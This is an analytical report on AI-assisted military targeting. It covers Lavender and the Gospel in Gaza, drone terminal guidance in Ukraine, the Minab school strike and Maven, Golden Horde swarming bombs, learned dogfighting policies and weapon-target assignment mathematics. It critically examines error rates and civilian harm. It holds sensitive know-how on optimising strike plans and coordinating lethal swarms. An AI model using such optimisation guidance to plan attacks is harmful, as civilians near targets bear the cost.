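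An enemy will also look for weaknesses in the software. Suppose the enemy adds 20 decoys to the 100 vehicles in the earlier example, and the sensor flags decoys as often as real launchers. The sensor will now produce 32 alerts on average, of which 18 are decoys, 9.5 are ordinary vehicles and 4.5 are launchers. The chance that an alert is right falls from 32% to 14%, although the sensor works as well as before. A laboratory test without decoys would not reveal this drop.

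The enemy can also disguise a launcher as an ordinary lorry. If the attackers respond by lowering the threshold for an alert, they will find more of the disguised launchers but also flag more real lorries. One army's deception can therefore put civilians at greater risk from the other. Printed patterns can make some recognition systems mislabel an object that any person would recognise at once, but mud and changing angles make these tricks less reliable outdoors than in a laboratory.

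Retraining can restore accuracy, as it did for Ukrainian drones after Russian camouflage and decoys made them less accurate in 2022. The improvement lasts only until the enemy changes its decoys again, so an accuracy figure from a war should include the date it was measured.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli system called Lavender. Their account relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war, according to Common Dreams. Lavender marked people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An older system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marked buildings.

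Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians during the first weeks of the war, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*. The article's sources put the system's error rate at about 10%. Intelligence staff reportedly arrived at that figure by manually checking a random sample of several hundred names. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were wrongly marked. It may not have held, because a check early in a war can't show how the system performed months later, and the staff judged each name against intelligence files that may have contained the same mistakes. Accounts also differ on what counted as an error. ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) quotes a source who said that 10% of the targets "were not members of the Hamas military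 wing at all", while Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) includes people with only a loose connection to militants among the errors. No outsider has published the sample, so the 10% remains an allegation, though a specific one from people who say they used the system.

The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Officers could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake this way, but not a man with the wrong name or one who had left Hamas years earlier.

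According to the same reporting, the army also allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. ScheerPost's headline applies the figure of 100 to every Hamas official, which the sources did not claim. The error rate does not measure these deaths, which can occur even when the software has identified the militant correctly.

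The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said the computer's output was only advisory and people made the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It denied using AI to identify terrorists, and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes and chose munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. But it did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI*. The two accounts mostly disagree about how much the officers checked. A record of how long each review took and how often officers rejected a name would do much to settle this, but the military has not released one.

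There is even less evidence about the Gospel's accuracy. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, an earlier +972 report said that the system generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". These descriptions concern its output, and the reporting contains no error rate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also refers to the organisation's documentation of Israel's automated tools in Gaza, only some of which use AI.

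### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The figures from Ukraine are for hitting an object that a pilot has chosen. A small attack drone normally needs a pilot until impact, but jamming often cuts the link between them over the last few hundred metres. The link can also fail when the drone drops behind trees or a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the video, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails.

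The most widely repeated estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar, who wrote about Ukraine's autonomous drones for CSIS in March 2025. She put the success rate at 10–20% for manually controlled drones and around 70–80% for drones with autonomous guidance. At those rates, a unit would need five to ten drones per hit without autonomous guidance and fewer than two with it.

The software plausibly improves the success rate, because a drone that can keep flying after losing its link avoids one of the main causes of failure. The exact figures are more doubtful. They appear to rest on reports from Ukrainian soldiers, officials and developers, and the developers have a financial interest in reporting success. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. If the best crews received it first, their skill would explain part of the rise.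 The figures also depend on whether they count every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on.

Even a hit rate of 80% would not show that the software can recognise a lawful target, because the pilot makes that judgement. Terminal guidance also creates risks that a hit rate can't measure. If a civilian walks up to the vehicle after the link fails, the pilot can neither see the civilian nor call off the drone. The software may also lose track of the vehicle behind smoke and lock onto another one nearby.

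Ukrainian developers say they keep people in charge of the strike. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Matviyuk, a representative of the drone maker Aero Center, said that "the direct impact is always carried out by the operator’s command" to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said the same. These are the companies' own accounts of their practice, and they do not cover Russian drones like the one that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

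### Iran and the Minab school

The United States used AI-supported targeting on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that the administration later put the total at 11,000, while critics were questioning Maven's accuracy. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were the right ones.

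The worst known mistake came on the first day, when at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iran reported at least 168 deaths, a figure that Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) repeats. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gives at least 175.

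President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence. Analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk cruise missile, a weapon Iran does not have, and a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. In September a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House responded by dismissing the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reported, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

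The missiles appear to have hit what the planners aimed at, but their accuracy could not make up for an outdated entry in the target database. US military intelligence had listed the site for years as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although satellite images had shown new walls and entrances for almost a decade. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus, which cites Bloomberg's investigation.

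The role of AI in the Minab strike is less clear. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

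Others blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who described outdated data, and notes that reviewers who didn't compare new satellite photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the entry. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can approve a target that software has proposed from a bad record. Palantir's denial and the investigators' findings can both be true. The software may have worked as designed while the staff relied on it for a check that it did not perform.

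Early reports that a chatbot had chosen the school have proved the least reliable. Claude does not directly create targets, but it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, according to The New York Times (2026). Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part. The later Vals AI test did not establish that any of the models it covered had contributed to the strike.

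The Pentagon's full report could resolve some of this. Officials have described it as nearly complete for months, but top officials wanted to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In mid-November a Pentagon official still declined to discuss the strike, citing an ongoing investigation. Until the report comes out, it is fair to say that AI-supported planning was part of the process that killed these children, but not that an AI system mistook their school for a barracks. There is no public count of other civilian deaths in Iran from AI-supported targeting.

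### Better sensing and civilian harm

Minab was a failure to choose a lawful target. Recognition scores do not measure whether a target is lawful, because a building's appearance does not always show how it is used. Writing in *Testing the Limits* with a former OpenAI team lead, Jessica Dorsey (2026), a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, argues that AI companies' "red lines" on fully autonomous weapons set a low bar and distract from the tools already used to select, prioritise and validate targets. A useful test of these tools would include buildings whose use has changed, such as schools that used to be barracks.

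Better sensing could plausibly still protect civilians, because attackers who can tell a launcher from a crane lorry have less reason to bomb both. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour, partly because people can validate its AI's labels. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

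A check of this kind might well have saved the school in Minab, where the relevant images and the analyst's note already existed. But nobody has published figures showing that civilian deaths fell after a military adopted these tools.

Better information can also make attacks deadlier for civilians. A third Israeli system, which its users called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. The more reliably such a system works, the more often bombs hit homes with children inside.

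Speed can also cancel out a gain in accuracy. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 objects a day and 10% of them are wrong. If new software halves the error rate but lets the same staff strike 400 objects a day, daily mistakes rise from 10 to 20. Before the Iran war, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon could have used the time saved to check each target more thoroughly, but the order for a massive opening assault left staff with less time to finalise targets.

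The military had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme had lost its mission before the war, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority. According to Focus, the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site before the missiles struck.

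## How weapons change their plan after launch

If anyone had reviewed the Minab site before the strike, they would at least have seen the plan that the missiles carried out. An adaptive weapon's plan is incomplete at launch, so what people can check beforehand depends on what can trigger a change, what the weapon may change in response, and what stays fixed.

A weapon assigned one target before launch changes only its steering by itself. If wind pushes a missile off course, or the tank it is aimed at moves, the guidance software corrects the flight path towards the same tank. Some of these weapons also have a radio link, so an operator can send them to a different target during the flight. A person then makes the change and can check the new target first.

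### Approved plays: the Golden Horde programme

A weapon with approved plays might start one when a neighbouring weapon is lost or a new target appears. People set the list of plays, the conditions for starting them and the permitted targets, and the weapon does not change these. The best-documented case is Golden Horde, which put radios and new software into ordinary US glide bombs.

In 2019, after giving up on Gray Wolf, a swarming cruise missile, the Air Force started an effort to make existing munitions cooperate and moved Gray Wolf's money to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL's New Goal*. Host (2020) reported that officers wanted weapons that could regroup and set new priorities if some of their targets were already gone. People would load a playbook of plays for that mission before take-off.

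*GOLDEN HORDE COLOSSEUM*, a fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory, compares changing the plan after launch to changing a play in American football. The coach calls a play from the sideline, but after the players see how the other team has lined up, they may switch to another play they all already know before the ball moves. The bombs also carried "rules of engagement". The phrase normally means orders telling soldiers when they may use force, but here it meant software constraints that a mission planner loaded in advance. These set out what the bombs could and couldn't do, and what should happen if the software found no acceptable option.

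The Small Diameter Bomb has no engine. Engineers replaced the laser seeker in its nose with a radio, a processor and a receiver that homes in on GPS jammers. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021) describes how the institute adapted software it had written for powered drones. A gliding bomb can't hold a constant speed or height, so the software had to check that a bomb had enough range left before giving it a new target. Every bomb ran the whole program, so the group could carry on after losing a member.

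On 15 December 2020 an F-16 released two of the bombs. They made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The software applied the preloaded rules, found that the jammer was not the highest-priority target, and selected the two highest-ranked targets. But the bombs carried the wrong software load, so the new commands never reached their navigation systems, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead. The part of the software under test had still worked, and AFRL quoted the project's chief investigator as saying he was "very pleased".

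Because of the fault, the bombs did not carry out the plan the software chose. They fell instead at a fail-safe location meant for such a failure, which showed the value of a fixed fallback. An observer who saw only the craters would have concluded that the bombs had picked that location themselves.

The team corrected the software, tested it in simulations with real hardware, and flew again on 19 February 2021 with four bombs. This time a new target appeared during the flight. According to AFRL, the bombs divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

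Two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 25 May 2021, in the third and last Golden Horde test flight. A ground station sent the bombs the coordinates of a new high-priority target, and the bombs selected which of them would attack it. AFRL (2021) reported that two bombs made a synchronised attack on one target, and two others coordinated their attacks on two other targets. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* adds that the bombs struck every planned target.

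AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they would engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator had already selected. That description is hard to reconcile with a target that appears during flight, unless planners had listed that specific target in advance. If they had listed only a type of target, the bombs themselves selected which target of that type to attack, and would count as autonomous on the understanding that the chair of the CCW group recorded in 2026. AFRL's phrase "pop-up target" could refer to either case.

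All of these accounts come from organisations that ran or built the programme, and the bombs flew over test ranges. The flights are good evidence that bombs can share information, divide up targets and time their arrival, but no evidence that the bombs could recognise what they were about to hit. The receiver in the nose was there to detect jamming and would not have registered a bus parked beside the target.

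The Air Force never put the bombs into service, and it cancelled planned flights with a collaborative version of a decoy missile. In June 2021 General Arnold Bunch, who led the command responsible for developing Air Force weapons, said that the technology was "not moving into a program of record", according to Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions*. He said that live tests cost a lot of money and labour, and that he wanted to try new ideas in a virtual environment first. Eight teams won places to compete in that environment, which AFRL called the Colosseum.

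By November 2022 Golden Horde was "coming to closure", a senior Air Force official said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lessons from Golden Horde went to the Colosseum and to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a programme to build uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters.

### How a group shares out its targets

A group of drones that replans can respond to almost any change in its shared picture, including a lost drone, a new target or a blocked route. It may change which drone attacks what, in what order and by which route. The objective and parameters stay fixed during a mission, though people can change them between missions. West and colleagues give the example of a route-clearing robot that soldiers might tell to put speed above stealth after a new threat assessment.

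Even a small group of weapons has far more possible plans than any playbook contains. If each of six bombs can go to any of six targets, there are 46,656 ways to assign them, not counting differences in route and timing. Software searches these plans for the one that scores best on its objective.

The drones also need the same information about what has happened. Suppose drones A, B and C are heading for launchers 1, 2 and 3, in order of priority, and A crashes. If B and C both receive news of the crash, B switches to launcher 1 and C to launcher 2. If only C receives it, C switches to launcher 2 on the assumption that B has moved to launcher 1, but B is still heading for launcher 2. Both drones hit launcher 2, and launcher 1, the most important, survives even though each drone followed its rule correctly.

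Jamming makes such gaps common, and larger groups make them harder to avoid. Three drones form 3 pairs, 25 form 300 and 300 form 44,850. In a mesh network, drones relay messages, so not every pair has to communicate directly, but traffic still grows quickly as drones are added. Largely for this reason, some Ukrainian analysts thought in the spring of 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times.

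Some weapons avoid the problem by barely communicating. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, in service for more than 20 years, can divide targets by firing order, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which shows its place in the attack order. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

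### What swarm programmes had shown by late 2026

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine and says people routinely apply it to large Russian raids with Shahed drones. A hundred drones that each follow a preset route make up a raid, but they don't count as replanning unless they respond to one another.

In January 2026 the Pentagon tested a drone swarm at Camp Blanding in Florida as part of a project called Swarm Forge. A defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that one operator commanded three armed drones of different types, which hit their targets at nearly the same time. Auterion, the American company that supplied the software, says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled tasks such as navigation. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says that when the swarm loses a drone,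 another automatically takes over its target, but he is the only source for this claim.

Meier also says that the software can support hundreds of drones. The largest group the company had demonstrated by that January was about 20, as Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*. Because the number of pairs grows so fast, a successful demonstration with 20 drones is weak evidence that the software can handle 200.

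Shield AI, another American company, has made the clearest claim of full replanning. In a test in Oklahoma, one of its V-BAT drones circled high up and relayed messages to fast Hornet attack drones. According to RBC-Ukraine, citing Defence Blog, the company says its Hivemind software started with only a general plan, then recalculated routes and redistributed targets between the drones in flight without human help. If that is accurate, the test went further than Golden Horde's plays. However, the account comes from the company that sells the software, and nobody reports how good the new plans were.

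People disagree about whether Ukraine uses drone swarms yet. Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems". Alex Fink is the US chief executive of Swarmer, which makes such systems. Four months earlier, Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, had told the news agency AFP that swarms were "currently in the testing phase" (*Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, The Standard).

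The two men probably mean different things by the word. Fink says Swarmer's early technology has been in combat since April 2024. In one mode, the software sends several drones to an area and pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. The first reported success, in September 2025, involved one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and the company says it has since tested groups of up to 25. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, flies drones to a set area, where they circle until the operator assigns them targets.

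In all of these systems people still choose the targets, and the software mostly decides how the drones get there. Fink says the technology can't yet be trusted to judge "what's a valid target". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company works on autonomy for single drones as well as groups, calls swarms "totally overhyped". He sells an alternative, so his scepticism calls for as much caution as Fink's enthusiasm. Texty reported in November 2026 that Ukrainian troops had also begun to use group control to carry supplies to the front, and had doubled their deliveries in a month. That seems a sensible place to start, since a planning error there usually means losing a load of supplies.

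Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Even if true, the report would be evidence of autonomy but not necessarily of adaptation, because the drones could have followed one unchanging routine, as the Harpy does.

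The evidence on Russia's V2U is better. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) reports that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat" and has kept refining its use despite civilian casualties. The report draws on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones. The same month, The Decoder cited CSIS for the view that humans still make all attack decisions, but its article was about Ukraine's robots and drones, so the two findings are compatible.

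An article in *Military Thought*, the Russian defence ministry's magazine, claims that groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones, the Russian version of the Shahed, use AI to divide up the roles of scout, decoy and attacker. The article says such a swarm overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400% in February 2026, according to TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*. It is unclear what the percentage measures. It may mean that three or four times as many drones arrived as the defenders could handle, but enough ordinary drones could do the same.

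China's Jiutian, a large drone that carries smaller ones, flew on 11 December 2025. It can release more than 100 loitering munitions from a height of 15,000 metres, according to Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE*. The flight shows that the carrier works, but not that the munitions would divide up targets after release. Chinese engineers flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, but keeping formation is much easier than dividing up targets while an enemy shoots down some of the group.

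### Policies learned by trial and error

A weapon with a learned policy can change what it does many times a second as new sensor readings arrive, but the policy, the rule that selects its actions, stays fixed. Engineers often produce such policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that score well.

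Take a program that learns to dogfight in a simulator. At each step it receives a description of the situation, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and picks an action, such as a hard left turn. It scores 1 for shooting down the opponent and 0 for anything else. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole fight, but later rewards usually count for less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

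Here r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. If γ is 0.9, a win ten steps away counts for 0.35 of an immediate win, and one twenty steps away for only 0.12, so the program will favour quick kills. If the designer sets γ closer to 1, the program will give later wins more weight.

The program also has to work out which of its many turns helped it win. One common method keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and moves it slightly towards the result of each fight. Suppose a win counts as 1, a defeat counts as 0, and each fight moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. If the estimate for turning left starts at 0.50, it rises to 0.55 after a win, then falls to 0.495 after a defeat in the next fight. Each fight changes the estimates only slightly, but they settle over millions of fights. A dogfight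 has far too many situations to list, so a neural network makes the estimates, applying what it has learned from one situation to similar ones. The final rule is spread across the network's numbers, so testers have no written version to read.

To discover what works, the program must also try actions that turn out badly. Most such training happens in a simulator, where a crash does no real damage, so any errors in the simulation carry over into the policy.

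In 2020, eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials with programs that flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, which a small company called Heron Systems had trained with reinforcement learning, beat an experienced human pilot by five fights to none. It had two advantages that it would have lacked in a real fight. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, and it took head-on shots that safety rules forbid pilots to practise.

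DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft in May 2024, according to Military Times' *Shield AI unveils X-BAT autonomous vertical takeoff fighter jet* (2025). The flights showed that a learned policy could still work when moved from a simulator to a real aircraft, under close supervision. Engineers rewrote the software between flights, changing more than 100,000 lines over 21 flights.

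The newest flights involve aircraft that the Air Force is buying. In February 2026 Hivemind flew Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the first two CCA models, and handled mission changes during the flight, according to *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that CCAs first flew in formation on 26 October, when Hivemind flew several of them as they practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or which models they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. In a separate test, the software carried out directives from an F-22 pilot.

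The US Navy's version is less advanced but better documented. In December 2025, Hivemind flew two real target drones off California, where they guarded patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft while a simulated fighter led the mission. When the enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded as tasked, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

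These flights are weaker evidence about learned policies than the X-62A's dogfights, although the aircraft are closer to service. Programmers can write rules by hand for holding formation or defending an area, so an aircraft could succeed at either without a learned policy. When a YFQ-44A fired an inert missile at a digital target in July 2026, the Air Force said that a human operator, not the software, still decides whether to release any weapon, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*.

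### Does any weapon in service learn in use?

A weapon that learned in use would change its plan based on its own results, and only the limits people had set on its learning would stay fixed. No weapon in service is publicly known to work this way, though some people believe such weapons are close or already exist.

*How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* (Kirichenko, 2025) quotes a Russian military blogger who declared, "All weapons are learning". He described an anti-tank missile that misses and instantly sends data back to its helicopter, which then launches a second missile that already "knows" how to counter the tank's evasion. He named no missile that does this, and Kirichenko allows that the blogger may be overstating AI's immediate impact.

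Some of what people call learning is only estimation. A tracking filter that raises its estimate of a truck's speed updates its data on that truck, but it will apply the same rule to the next one. A V2U that takes over a missed target is not learning either, because the rule for taking over was there at launch.

In all the documented examples, people make the updates. West and colleagues point to electronic-warfare aircraft, for which specialists in or near the war zone update the libraries of enemy radar signals. Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. The company readily promotes what its products can do, so it would have little reason to present overnight updates as a goal if its aircraft already learned during a mission.

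Useful learning in combat may also be difficult for practical reasons. A drone that hits its target destroys itself, so it must first transmit anything it has learned. Jamming blocks those transmissions, so results from failed flights are the most likely to be missing. A program that learned only from the reports it received would overestimate how well its tactics work.

Combat also provides few examples to learn from. In 20 attacks, a tactic that works half the time has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least 12 times. Software that adjusted itself after 20 attacks could easily adopt a tactic that had only been lucky, and an enemy who understood this could let a bad tactic succeed a few times so that the software would adopt it.

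The software may not detect its own failures. West and colleagues report that, in one training exercise, US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The system didn't recognise them as people, so it registered no error that could be used for retraining. Somebody had to notice that the Marines had got through, find the images and label them before retraining could help.

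None of this rules out a secret programme, or modest learning in some small part of a weapon, such as how it handles jamming. Either would be hard to detect from wreckage. Investigators who recover one drone can copy its software, but they can't tell whether the drone or its makers last changed it. They would need two drones that left the factory with identical software and came down with different versions, and would have to rule out an update in between.

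## How maximum damage becomes a calculation

Weapons that reassign targets among themselves in flight have to rank thousands of possible plans, and so does the software that drafts a strike list at a headquarters. Both need an objective function, the quantity that an optimising system is designed to maximise or minimise. The usual objective function for weapons comes from the weapon-target assignment problem in mathematics. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related problem in handling hazardous materials, describes the aim as allocating missiles to enemy locations "so as to inflict maximum damage".

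### The formula

The problem of assigning weapons to targets goes back to Manne's *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958), which related it to the more familiar problem of assigning staff to jobs. In the simplest staffing problem, each job takes one person and the benefits add up. Assigning weapons is more complicated because they can miss, and because several can go to the same target, where the second adds less expected damage than the first.

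In modern notation, the software looks for the plan that makes this total as large as possible:

total = Σᵢ Vᵢ × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ]

Here Vᵢ is the value of destroying target i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons assigned to it. Π means "multiply these together" and Σ means "add these up". Each xᵢⱼ must be a whole number, and the attackers can't assign more weapons than they have.

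If a weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying a target, it has a 0.2 chance of failing. The chance that two such weapons both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.96. If the target is worth 10 points, the first weapon adds 8 points to the total, the second adds 1.6 and a third would add only 0.32. Because each extra weapon on the same target adds less, the formula tends to spread weapons across targets.

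Multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the weapons fail independently. If both would miss for the same reason, such as a jammer beside the target, the second weapon adds nothing and the chance of success stays at 0.8. The same error occurs when software combines alerts from sensors that share a blind spot.

Kline's 2018 dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, surveys the mathematics since Manne. Most of this work concerns missile defence, where the "targets" are incoming missiles and the "weapons" are interceptors. Researchers usually minimise the value that survives instead of maximising the damage, which leads to the same plan.

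Kline lists the terms shared by the main versions of the problem, which include target values, kill probabilities, weapon stocks and costs, but not civilian harm. This omission matters less when the target is a missile in flight, though debris can still kill people. Some researchers have also applied the problem to planning attacks, where civilians may live next to the targets.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

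With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) ways to assign each weapon a target. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

If all the weapons are alike, the software can find the best plan by placing them one at a time, each where it adds the most. With different types of weapon, this method can produce a much worse plan. Suppose two targets are worth 10 points each. The first weapon has a 0.9 chance against target 1 and 0.8 against target 2, while the second has 0.8 against target 1 and only 0.1 against target 2. Under this method, the first weapon goes to target 1 for an expected 9 points, and the second can then add only 1, for a total of 10. Swapping the two weapons gives 16.

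Mathematicians proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that always finds the best plan quickly, and most experts doubt that one exists. Programmers therefore often use heuristics, which find a good plan fast but don't guarantee that it is the best. Kline counts a heuristic as "real-time" if it finishes between an enemy missile's launch and its impact. He also reports that about 21% of the time, one commercial solver using the standard formula wrongly labelled a plan as the best.

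Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that no existing exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own could solve cases with 80 of each. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut* that a newer method handles 10,000 of each on a laptop, and finds exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

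NP-completeness is therefore a poor reason to expect that software can't plan large-scale attacks. Some cases may still be slow to solve, and a drone's small processor has less computing power and less time than a laptop. But at a headquarters the search is no longer the main obstacle, and the quality of the plan depends more on the numbers that people and sensors put into the formula.

### Who sets the target values

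*On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) offered a convenient method for use when the values of the individual targets are "assumed known". Most later work starts from the same assumption, so the values have to come from outside the mathematics.

Missile defence at least has a way to estimate them. Kline describes one version of the problem in which each thing the defenders want to protect has a value, and each incoming missile has a probability of destroying it, so a missile heading for a power station matters more than one heading for an empty field.

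Attackers have to rely more on judgement. The US military's targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), bases a target's importance on what it could contribute to the commander's objectives, and makes the commander responsible for setting priorities. But a list of priorities only ranks targets, and the formula requires a measure of how much more one target is worth than another.

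Suppose a commander has two weapons and ranks target C above target A. Each weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying C and a 0.8 chance of destroying A. If the staff assign 12 points to C and 10 to A, the best plan is to fire one weapon at each target. If they assign 100 and 10, the best plan is to fire both weapons at C, which gives an expected score of 99, compared with 98 for firing one at each. Both sets of values match the commander's ranking, so an officer who approved only the ranking has not chosen between the plans.

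A weapon that can attack targets that appear after launch needs values for targets nobody has seen yet. One obvious method is a table that assigns points to each type of target, such as launchers and radars. Such a table gives a launcher that has fired its last missile the same value as a loaded one, although the empty launcher is worth much less to the attackers.

### An example with two weapons

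Take three targets and two identical weapons. The numbers are invented and have no units.

Target A is worth 10 points, and a weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. Target B is worth 8, with a chance of 0.5. Target C is worth 12, with a chance of 0.9, but a strike on C would also kill 6 civilians on average. One weapon therefore adds, on average, 8 points at A, 4 at B or 10.8 at C.

If the objective function includes only damage, the best plan is to attack A and C, for 18.8 points. The same attack would score 18.8 with no civilians nearby, because any harm left out of the function counts as zero. This can happen without the designers ever deciding that the 6 people don't matter.

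One remedy is a constraint, a condition that a plan must meet regardless of its score. If the staff rule out C, the best plan is A and B, which scores 12 points. The constraint lowers the damage score by 6.8 points and the expected number of deaths by 6.

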